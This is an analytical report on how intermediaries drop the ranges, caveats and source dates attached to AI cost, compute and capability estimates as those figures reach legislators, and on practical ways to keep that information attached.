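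None of these ratios is precise. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's chip-hours is wrong by a factor of three, the ratio of 14 could be as low as 5 or as high as 42. Even at the low end, GPT-4 would have cost several times as much to train as DeepSeek-V3, so the briefing's comparison would still hold.

The age of GPT-4 is a more serious problem. CRS compares DeepSeek-V3's performance with that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it compares cost with GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before DeepSeek-V3. Over that period, better algorithms were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, and Epoch AI estimated that hardware of a given performance got 30% cheaper each year. Together, these trends would have made matching GPT-4 about 12 times cheaper by the time DeepSeek-V3 came out, or 5 to 34 times using the 95% interval for algorithms. A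 14-fold saving is therefore close to what an ordinary developer might have achieved, although DeepSeek-V3 was also a better model than GPT-4.

Comparing DeepSeek with a newer model from the same chart would have led to a quite different conclusion. The 2025 AI Index puts the cost of training Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in the summer of 2024, at $170 million. That is 30 times DeepSeek's figure, and the few months between the two releases explain very little of the difference. This comparison makes DeepSeek look exceptionally efficient, unless Meta was unusually wasteful.

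### Which losses matter to a legislator

The most important detail lost was how the cost was estimated. According to the briefing, DeepSeek's low costs led some people to question large investments in AI infrastructure, and its success renewed the debate about whether export controls on chips work. A legislator weighing either question needs to know whether DeepSeek trained its model for a fraction of the American cost. Adding "to rent the chips for the final training run" after the $79 million would have shown that the figure was comparable to DeepSeek's. Including the two models' release dates would have helped almost as much.

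The omitted costs matter to anyone setting a budget. The 2024 edition of the Index discussed training costs alongside plans for a National AI Research Resource, which would give universities and other outsiders the computing power for advanced research. If a committee set aside $79 million for a public model on the scale of GPT-4, the money would cover only chip rental for the final training run. With experiments and failed attempts included, Epoch AI's multipliers imply a rental bill of about $174 million, and possibly anything from $95 million to $316 million, excluding researchers' pay. Buying the hardware would cost several times as much.

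Losing several other details does no harm here. The estimate is in 2023 dollars, but inflation changed prices by only a few percent between GPT-4's training and 2023, and the difference between $78 million and $79 million won't change anyone's vote. Epoch AI's name wouldn't have helped a legislator interpret the comparison, and a staff member who wants to check the estimate can follow the link to the Index chapter, which names Epoch AI and links to the paper.

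The missing range makes little difference to the claim that GPT-4 cost far more than DeepSeek-V3, but it would matter a great deal in a bill that regulated only models costing more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 would be exempt at $40 million or $79 million and covered under Altman's account. The uncertainty in its chip-hours alone could put the cloud estimate on either side of the threshold. Such a bill would have to define which costs count, and a regulator would need the developer's records to apply it.

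## Why ranges and caveats drop out as findings are passed on

The Congressional Research Service copied the cost of GPT-4 accurately but left out the explanation of what the figure covered. Researchers have studied similar omissions in health news, medical papers, epidemic models and official statistics. None of these studies used AI forecasting data, so their percentages may not apply to it. But they suggest several reasons why intermediaries drop ranges and caveats, and some tested whether readers mind seeing a range.

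### Exaggeration that starts near the source

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked where exaggeration in science news, often blamed on journalists, begins. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by turning a correlation between wine and cancer into a claim that wine causes cancer.

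| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Based on these figures, roughly 70–85% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a press release that had already exaggerated. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

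Press officers may fear that caveats put journalists off. Sumner and colleagues found that caveats were rare, but saw no sign that they reduced coverage. Journalists covered 69% of the press releases that qualified a causal claim and 51% of those that didn't, although the sample was small and the true difference could be zero. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer exaggerated causal claims in university press releases after Sumner and colleagues published their study in 2014.

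AI data can lose caveats just as early, as Stanford HAI's figure for computing capacity did between a chapter and that chapter's highlights. But Sumner and colleagues mainly measured claims that had grown stronger. A briefing that prints METR's central estimate without the interval makes a more precise claim about AI but not a stronger one, and their study doesn't show how often that happens.

### How citations add authority without adding evidence

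A claim can also gain authority simply because many people repeat it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the papers that discussed the belief that beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them. Those citations formed 220,553 chains supporting the belief, each leading from one paper through others to an earlier one.

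The number of citation paths grows much faster than the evidence. If three reports each cite the same three surveys, and each survey cites the same two datasets, there are 18 paths from the reports to the data but only two datasets.

Greenberg identified three distortions. Authors cited papers that supported the belief more often than papers that weakened it, papers without new data spread it further, and some authors presented a hypothesis as fact when they cited it. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on a type of lung surgery, where 51 follow-up studies mostly cited one another. Only two papers in that network cited an article that questioned whether the surgery worked.

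Some AI reports show similar faults. Negele and colleagues supported a high forecast of AI's power demand with another high one and left out a lower one from Epoch AI. The Government Office for Science cited a Federal Reserve note for a claim about AGI, but the note doesn't discuss AGI. These are single cases, and nobody has mapped the citations of Epoch AI's or METR's figures as Greenberg did for claims about beta amyloid in muscle.

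Irrigation statistics are a closer parallel to a relayed AI figure. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two of them, one about food and one about water, back through decades of documents. The researchers recorded where each trail ended, and whether the last document made the claim at all and, if so, cited a source for it. The network for the food statistic has 764 documents but only 660 citations, so at least 104 documents cite no other document in the network. The trails therefore do not all lead back to a single original measurement.

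Most AI figures are easier to trace. A congressional staff member can get from the GPT-4 figure to Epoch AI's paper in two clicks, but only if the links still work and they choose to follow them.

### Why users can be more certain than producers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are uncertain because they know its weaknesses. People who use that knowledge without having produced it are more confident because they see only the finished result. Outsiders who distrust the institution, or prefer a rival technology, are also uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the producers therefore dips in the middle. MacKenzie developed the idea while studying how engineers establish the accuracy of nuclear missiles.

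In *Wrong, but Useful*, Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013) found much the same pattern in British disease modelling. They interviewed 24 scientists, policymakers and advisers, and read official documents, mostly about the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. One modeller said it was hard to persuade policymakers to rely on a model while also telling them it was wrong. One user assumed that scientists had checked the model before it arrived.

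The language also became more certain on the way to Parliament. A paper presented one model as a way to "explore" the expected effect of different policies. But David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under each policy. The paper on another model listed seven kinds of uncertainty, but only in its online supplementary material.

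Some of the users whom Christley and colleagues interviewed wanted to know more about the uncertainty, though they felt unable to judge it. Producers also aren't always the most cautious. Christley and colleagues cite Myanna Lahsen's research on climate modellers, who were "certainly not critics" of their own models.

For AI data, METR and Epoch AI are the producers, and think tanks and the AI Index are the users in the middle. A main author of METR's original paper has complained that people overstate how precise time horizons are, as MacKenzie's argument would predict. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Egan's report came out without intervals even though at least two of its reviewers knew Epoch AI's data well.

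### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Charles Manski also blames incentives. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2019), he argues that economists and other researchers routinely give exact predictions and estimates that aren't credible because their data and assumptions can't support them.

His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which tells the US Congress how much a bill would add to or subtract from the federal deficit. In 2017, the CBO estimated that a Republican health care bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Another economist, Alan Auerbach, had written that some estimates of how tax changes affect revenue are so uncertain that one could honestly report half or twice the figure. If that applied to the health bill, the range would be about $170 billion to $670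 billion.

Manski finds that both the people who report findings and the people who receive them have incentives to leave out uncertainty. Statistical agencies worry that legislators will cut their funding if they admit too many doubts. Consultants believe that clients want a single number. A former CBO director told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges, and Manski thinks the public also rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty (2022)* warns US officials to expect people at all levels to try to suppress uncertainty. These incentives are plausible, but Manski admits that most of the evidence for them consists of casual remarks, and nobody in his account measured how strong they are.

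Source groups have some of the same incentives. Epoch AI depends partly on donations and counts its media mentions, so it benefits when people quote its numbers. Yet Epoch AI and METR both publish intervals for many of their main results, and intermediaries then leave the intervals out.

An official who treats one number as exact also has no reason to pay for a better estimate or to hedge, even when doing so would be sensible. Suppose a ministry has £100 million to prepare for AI. Each pound spent preparing for fast progress brings £3 of benefit if progress is fast and £1 if it is slow. Each pound spent preparing for slow progress brings £1 if progress is fast and £2 if it is slow.

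An official who has only a central forecast of fast progress will spend everything on that case. If progress turns out to be slow, the ministry gets £100 million less benefit than it could have. Splitting the money two to one in favour of fast progress limits the shortfall to £67 million, whether progress is fast or slow. Manski calls this approach minimax regret because it makes the largest possible shortfall, or regret, as small as it can be.

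### Whether readers lose trust when they see a range

Intermediaries might reasonably leave ranges out if giving a range made readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

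In the first experiment, people read a short text with a number in it, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). One group saw only the number. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Number alone | With a range | With a warning in words |
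|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or in the writers, whereas the warning in words reduced trust in both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, however, they found that ranges slightly reduced trust in the number, but not in its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found a similar result for COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

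In the third experiment, people who read "an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no less certain than people who read "116,000" did. This suggests that the word "estimated" in Stanford HAI's takeaway about Grok 4's carbon emissions did little to warn readers that another group's figure was twice as high.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers who see METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under 2 hours to over 20, may notice the uncertainty without realising how large it is. An intermediary may need to explain what each end of the range would mean.

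These findings are an imperfect guide to how officials would react, because the participants were members of the public and the numbers described the past or present. The findings are more relevant to estimates of an existing model's compute or time horizon than to a forecast for 2030. Earlier research was also less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews one study of environmental risks in which about a third of people thought the government seemed less competent when it discussed a range.

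### The case for leaving the range out

Briefings have little room for explanation. A range like "(95% interval: 2 to 20 hours)" takes only six words, but explaining what it leaves out, such as errors in METR's human times, takes far more. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* notes that most policymakers are more comfortable with a single undisputed number, and that a long list of every uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them either. It recommends that scientists identify the uncertainties that matter most to the decision.

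Politicians have even less room in a speech. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* quotes an academic who didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" when discussing a minimum price for alcohol, and only wanted them to acknowledge that the figures came from a model. But the van der Bles experiments suggest that a word like "estimated" won't convey the uncertainty. The omitted range, from 5 to 75 fewer deaths, might well affect whether the policy seems worthwhile.

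The decision may also be the same anywhere in the range, as in the comparison of GPT-4's training cost with DeepSeek-V3's. Manski gives a rule for when someone can safely ignore every case except the central one. Let p be the probability of that case, and let a and b be the benefits that the best and second-best actions would bring in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most that anyone could gain by considering the other cases is:

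maximum gain = (1 − p) − p × (a − b)

If the central case has a probability p of 0.9 and the best action in it is ahead by 0.2, the result is −0.08, so considering the other cases can't help. If p is only 0.5 and the lead is the same, considering them could bring a gain of up to 0.4. Ignoring the range is therefore safe when the central case is very likely and one action is clearly better in it. The claim "GPT-4 cost more than DeepSeek-V3" meets the first condition, but "AI will handle month-long tasks by early 2028" probably doesn't.

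Some rules can't work without a single number. Manski accepts that the US government needs one population figure for each state to share out seats in Congress. The EU has to decide whether a model is above or below its compute threshold. The European Food Safety Authority faces the same problem when decision-makers want to know only whether something is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* says that decision-makers must first define how certain they need to be, and scientists can then give a plain yes or no.

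People can also use ranges to justify delay. According to the National Academies, the tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. *The practice of climate simulation and its social and political context* (Petersen, 2008) describes how critics of cutting carbon emissions pointed to the uncertainty in climate models. Lobbyists for coal and oil often considered only the low end of the official projections, while some environmental lobbyists treated the high end as the most likely. Opponents of AI regulation could similarly use the bottom of METR's interval, and supporters the top.

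Leaving out the range doesn't prevent this, because anyone can look it up and accuse the briefing of hiding it. A wide range can also be a reason to act, just as people buy insurance because they don't know what will happen. In Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), Manski criticises both sides of the climate debate for claiming more certainty than the science supports, and recommends treating climate policy as insurance against catastrophe.

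The arguments about room and relevance are stronger for a briefing that serves one known decision than for one whose figures other people will reuse, because the writer can't know what later decisions will depend on. The House Science Committee, for instance, was still using OpenAI's 2018 compute figure five years later. A writer who omits a range because it doesn't affect the current decision also removes it for everyone who later copies the figure.

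### AI-written summaries as another layer

An official can now ask a language model to summarise a report, which adds a layer between the report and the reader. Researchers also use these models to write reports, and Sarma and colleagues had to correct overconfident claims in the drafts.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared almost 5,000 AI-written summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. A summary might, for instance, turn a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. The study tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA. Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, puts the rate of inaccurate conclusions at "up to 73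 per cent", which is the top of the range, and its opening doesn't give the bottom.

The study's abstract also describes AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to generalise too broadly, which is easy to misread because the figure is an odds ratio, 4.85. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries generalised too broadly, the odds would be 0.25, and multiplying them by 4.85 gives about 1.2, or a rate of 55%. The AI summaries would then be 2.7 times as likely to make the mistake. The study's 95% interval for the odds ratio, 3.06 to 7.70, would put the AI rate between 43% and 66%.

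The newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* reports that Claude was more faithful to the original texts, and that one lesson of the study is to avoid explicitly demanding accuracy in the prompt. It also notes that the study tested few types of prompt, that it used mostly medical research, and that experts wrote the human summaries. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to the models that officials use now.

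In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A patient who wants the gist of a medical study may not need to know who took part, but an official deciding whether AI can process benefit claims needs to know that METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks.

A sentence can mislead even if it contains no false number. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses generics, which are statements about a whole category without any quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It notes that language models often write generics and that different audiences may interpret them differently. The generic "AI can do 12-hour tasks" leaves out that METR's estimate was for one model, on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, and some readers will take it to mean that AI can do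 any job that takes a person 12 hours.

AI summaries are also harder to check than printed briefings. Every reader of a POSTnote sees the same text, so one person who spots a mistake can get it corrected for everyone. A chatbot may write a different summary for each official who asks, so if a summary omits METR's interval, the official who reads it may be the only person who could notice.

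## Ways to keep source, version and range attached to a figure

Intermediaries can prevent many of these losses. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, republishes Epoch AI's database of AI models. It keeps a good record of where the data came from and when, but it handles Epoch AI's confidence grades less well.

### How Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's data

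Our World in Data's interactive chart *Notable AI models* credits "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data". Readers can see from this label who made the estimates and that another organization has since processed them. A similar label on Stanford HAI's chart of carbon emissions would have shown that its Grok 4 estimate was derived from Epoch AI's data.

An intermediary's processing can produce new figures. As of August 2026, Our World in Data's own trend line showed training compute growing 4.3-fold a year since 2010, whereas Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold since 2010. The gap compounds to about 26% over ten years. A reader who saw only Epoch AI's name would assume that Epoch AI had calculated the 4.3-fold figure.

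The short credit gives only a year, which isn't enough for a file that Epoch AI updates daily. Our World in Data also gives the date it retrieved the data, which was 26 November 2026 in the version online in early December. The same page has the line "Last updated March 12, 2025". That date matches a version label in Our World in Data's internal file names, so it probably refers to the processing, not the data. A briefing writer who copied it would make the data look 20 months older than they are.

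Our World in Data keeps archived copies of its charts "frozen in time", each at its own address, for readers who need the exact chart. In December 2025 one of its ordinary addresses led to its chart *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025). By late November 2026 the same address led to *Notable AI models* (2026), a merged chart that also covers training compute and parameters. Anyone following an old link to that address would find the newer chart, but the archived copy of the earlier one remains.

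Each archive address includes the time as well as the date. On 10 December 2025, Our World in Data archived two versions of the datapoints chart minutes apart. Only the later one includes the warning that systems "can only be compared directly within the same domain", because a datapoint is a word for a language model and an image for a vision model.

Software handles most of this work, but it still takes some staff time. According to Our World in Data's *Automatic snapshot updates*, a program checks selected sources every day and proposes an update when the data have changed. A staff member reviews the proposal before accepting it.

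### What happens to the confidence grades

In September 2025, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) reduced Epoch AI's three grades to "albeit with some uncertainty". The newer chart page prints the full definitions, including the 90% intervals, but its text doesn't show which grade each model received.

Our World in Data uses colour in its chart to distinguish compute that the developer reported from compute that Epoch AI estimated, and explains in a processing note how it sorted the models. The distinction is useful, but an estimate based on a fully documented architecture has the same colour as one inferred from benchmark scores, even if Epoch AI graded the first Confident and the second Speculative.

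The grades were also missing from the underlying data in August. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic list of changes, covers a main table with eight columns, none of them for confidence. One new entry was the Chinese language model LongCat-2.0, with training compute of 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 0.8% above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Even if Epoch AI had given the entry its best grade, the 90% interval would run from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so nobody could tell from the estimate whether the model was over the threshold.

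Keeping the grades isn't technically difficult. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database, has columns for the confidence grade, the estimation method, the date of the last change, and lower and upper bounds on training compute. But an intermediary that copies every column can still describe the data wrongly. DataHub says the database has about 21,000 entries, while Epoch AI has counted only a few thousand models. Perhaps someone counted the lines in the file, where one model's notes can fill several.

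### Identifying one version of a changing database

A retrieval date helps only if someone can still get the data from that date, and Epoch AI offers only the current file for download.

The Research Data Alliance, an international group that develops ways to share research data, has a more complete method. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) recommends that a database keep its old values and record when each change took effect. When a user selects some data, the database stores the exact query and the time. It gives the stored query a permanent identifier and calculates a checksum, a short code that would change if the results did. Anyone who follows the identifier can rerun the query on the data as they were at that time or on the current data.

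If Stanford HAI had used such an identifier for its count of 61 notable models of 2024 in its 2025 edition, a reader could have rerun the query in February 2026 and found 98. The database could also have listed the models that made up the difference.

An identifier of this kind would only partly document a growth rate. Rauber and Parsons advise limiting stored queries to operations that give exactly the same result in any software, and they exclude even averages. The identifier could lead readers to the models behind Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate, but Epoch AI would have to separately publish the code that fits the trend.

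Rauber and Parsons reject version numbers that separate major changes from minor ones, because a correction that is minor for one user may be major for another. METR's time horizons support their argument, since the label "1.1" covers results from both before and after METR's March 2026 correction. A citation therefore needs the date as well as the version number.

They also advise against relying on saved copies of the data, because copies waste storage and are awkward to manage. That objection is weak for a database as small as Epoch AI's. If each copy took 20 megabytes, a year of daily copies would take 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An intermediary can't rebuild someone else's database, so saving the file is its best option.

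The International Organization for Standardization recommends the method in its guidelines for references, and several data repositories use at least part of it. Adopting it takes effort because the database's owner has to keep the stored queries working whenever it changes its software. The method can't recover data that the owner has had to delete for legal reasons, though the checksum would show that something had changed. The April 2025 version of Rauber and Parsons's own document has the time 08:30 in its title, but its permanent identifier was still "TBD".

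### Recording the whole chain with PROV

An identifier points to one version of one dataset, but a figure in a briefing may have passed through several organisations. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for describing that chain. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or chart. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Yolanda Gil, who now co-leads the AI Index's steering committee, contributed to the standard.

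As an example, the table uses simplified PROV notation to describe the AI Index's 2026 chart of training compute by sector. "Snapshot" means the Index's copy of Epoch AI's database.

| PROV statement | Meaning | Where Stanford HAI gives it |
|---|---|---|
| wasAttributedTo(snapshot, Epoch AI) | Epoch AI is responsible for the data | Line under the chart |
| wasDerivedFrom(snapshot, developers' documents) | Epoch AI took or estimated the values from published information | Footnote on the same page, in general terms |
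| used(drawing, snapshot) | The chart uses the data as of 12 February 2026 | Footnote eight pages earlier |
| wasAssociatedWith(drawing, Index team) | The Index team drew the chart | Line under the chart |
| wasGeneratedBy(chart, drawing) | The drawing produced this chart | Implied |

A patient reader can therefore already piece together most of the chain. With a PROV record, a computer could do this too, and when Epoch AI corrects a mistake, it could find every chart that used a particular snapshot.

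PROV also distinguishes copying from other ways of using a source. The $79 million figure for GPT-4 in the Congressional Research Service's briefing would be a "quotation" of the AI Index, and the Index's 2025 estimate would be a "revision" of its 2024 estimate. HAI's carbon figure for Grok 4 would be an ordinary derivation, so readers would know that HAI had calculated something new.

The snapshot needs its own entry because an entity in PROV has some fixed characteristics. For example, Moreau and Missier treat the BBC's news home page on 3 April 2012 as a different entity from the page on the next day. By the same logic, "Epoch AI's database" is too vague to be the source of a chart.

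Accurate PROV records can still leave out the range, because the standard has no built-in field for an uncertainty interval. Organisations can add their own, but they would have to agree on a name before other people's software could read it. PROV also doesn't check whether a derivation is real or a calculation is correct. If the PROV record is in a separate file, it doesn't carry over when someone pastes the chart into a slide.

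### Putting the range into words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns fixed probability ranges to certain terms. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In these terms, training compute for frontier language models has "very likely" grown between fourfold and sixfold a year. A minister could say that in a speech without reading out a confidence interval.

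Likelihood terms like the IPCC's work only for readers who know the scale. Epoch AI's grade "Likely", for example, stands for a 90% interval, which the IPCC would call "very likely". Converting an interval into words can also make it sound more reliable than it is. METR's 95% intervals would become "extremely likely", although they leave out some sources of error.

The IPCC uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The OECD could add a similar scale to its Capability Indicators, whose levels don't show how good the evidence is.

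The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) sets more general rules for British public bodies. They should cite a source that others can easily find and explain any important limitations, including uncertainty. The guidance also recommends picking the sentence a journalist would quote and checking that it wouldn't mislead out of context, a test that HAI's highlight about computing capacity would probably have failed.

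The standards cover research and modelling as well as official statistics, so they seem to apply when a British department quotes METR or Epoch AI in public. They don't apply to think tanks, and the regulator enforces them mainly by investigating concerns about particular figures, so a mistake can stand until someone notices it. Markson (2025), in *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms*, reports that the regulator still had to ask departments for more openness in a November 2025 review.

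The position of a caveat matters as well as its content. The Office for Statistics Regulation judges statements about uncertainty by both "what is said" and "where it's said". The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), guidance for producers of official statistics, advises against hiding vital warnings in footnotes or appendices. It gives a good example from the Department for Transport, whose headline finding was that drink-driving accidents killed "between 220 and 250 people" in 2016, with a central estimate of 230. Because the range comes first, a journalist who shortens the sentence is more likely to cut the central estimate than the range.

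### Rewriting one sentence

A typical briefing might contain this sentence:

Training compute is growing fivefold a year.

The Department for Transport's approach gives a version of 31 words:

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

| Addition | Mistake it helps to prevent |
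|---|---|
| "As of November 2026" | Treating an older estimate, such as the 4–5× that Epoch AI once recommended, as a sign that growth has since sped up |
| "Epoch AI estimates" | Crediting an intermediary, or taking the rate for a direct measurement |
| "frontier language models" and "since 2020" | Mixing up this rate with the 4.4× for AI models since 2010 |
| "four- to sixfold" and "90% interval" | Planning for exactly fivefold growth |

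The range matters most to someone who extends the trend. Over four more years, fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 625, fourfold growth by 256, and sixfold growth by 1,296.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, gives the fivefold rate, and Epoch AI's undated summary page gives the interval. Both cover frontier language models since 2020, so the interval almost certainly belongs to the same trend. The date was the hardest part to get right. A dashboard's update date doesn't show when Epoch AI last recalculated a given number, so "as of" is safer than "in".

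If 31 words are too many, 18 can keep most of the information:

Frontier language models' training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, November 2026).

This version loses the central estimate and the 90%. It's still much better than the original, unless a reader needs a single growth rate for a calculation.

### Who could act

Epoch AI could help others by publishing dated copies of its model database, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis does with old versions of economic series. Epoch AI already offers the March and July 2026 rounds of its polls as separate files, with the month in each file name. It also publishes 90% intervals with its data on how much computing power the leading AI developers use. METR and the AI Futures Project keep some of their old results or forecasts available.

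Source groups could also tell known users about corrections. Rauber (2023) points out that a database with stored queries can identify which studies a change affects. Epoch AI wouldn't need such a system to email the AI Index, which has been its client. An email in early 2024 might have stopped HAI from printing a forecast about training text that Epoch AI had already revised. Epoch AI asks users to email it about mistakes, so it could invite them to sign up for corrections at the same address. But the notices would reach only direct users, so a congressional analyst who relied on the Index wouldn't hear about a correction until HAI passed it on.

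Intermediaries could print a table of revisions in each edition. Our World in Data generates one automatically. Between 19 and 30 August 2026, its main table of Epoch AI's data gained three models and lost one, and another moved from "Language" to "Multiple domains". These changes shifted the end of the training compute trend line by about 0.6% and left the growth rate at 4.3-fold. The table of revisions is technical and doesn't explain why a model disappeared, but it gives users more information than the general warning in HAI's footnote. HAI could make a shorter table by comparing its saved copy of the database with the previous year's.

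Briefing services could credit both the organisation that made an estimate and the one that relayed it, with a short note such as "Epoch AI estimate, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index". This matters most when several figures in a briefing come from the same group through different intermediaries, because readers could then see that the figures aren't independent.

Licences are a minor obstacle for Epoch AI's data, which anyone may copy and republish with credit. They are a bigger obstacle for the OECD's venture capital data, which come from a private company. Rauber and Parsons's method can partly handle restricted data, because the identifier leads to a public description and the owner can still control who sees the data.

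Limited staff time is a better reason not to adopt the more elaborate methods. A think tank with one analyst on AI won't write PROV records for every chart, and probably shouldn't. Saving the downloaded file and putting the file's date in the caption takes a few minutes, and would have made many of the discrepancies between reports much easier to explain.

Page limits restrict how much of this detail a note can include. The 31-word sentence is 24 words longer than the original. In a four-page note with 2,000 words and ten borrowed figures, expanding every figure this way would add 240 words, or 12%. The writer could save space by naming a shared source and date once, and by giving full ranges only for figures that affect a decision. The experiments on trust suggest that including those ranges would reduce the note's credibility only slightly.
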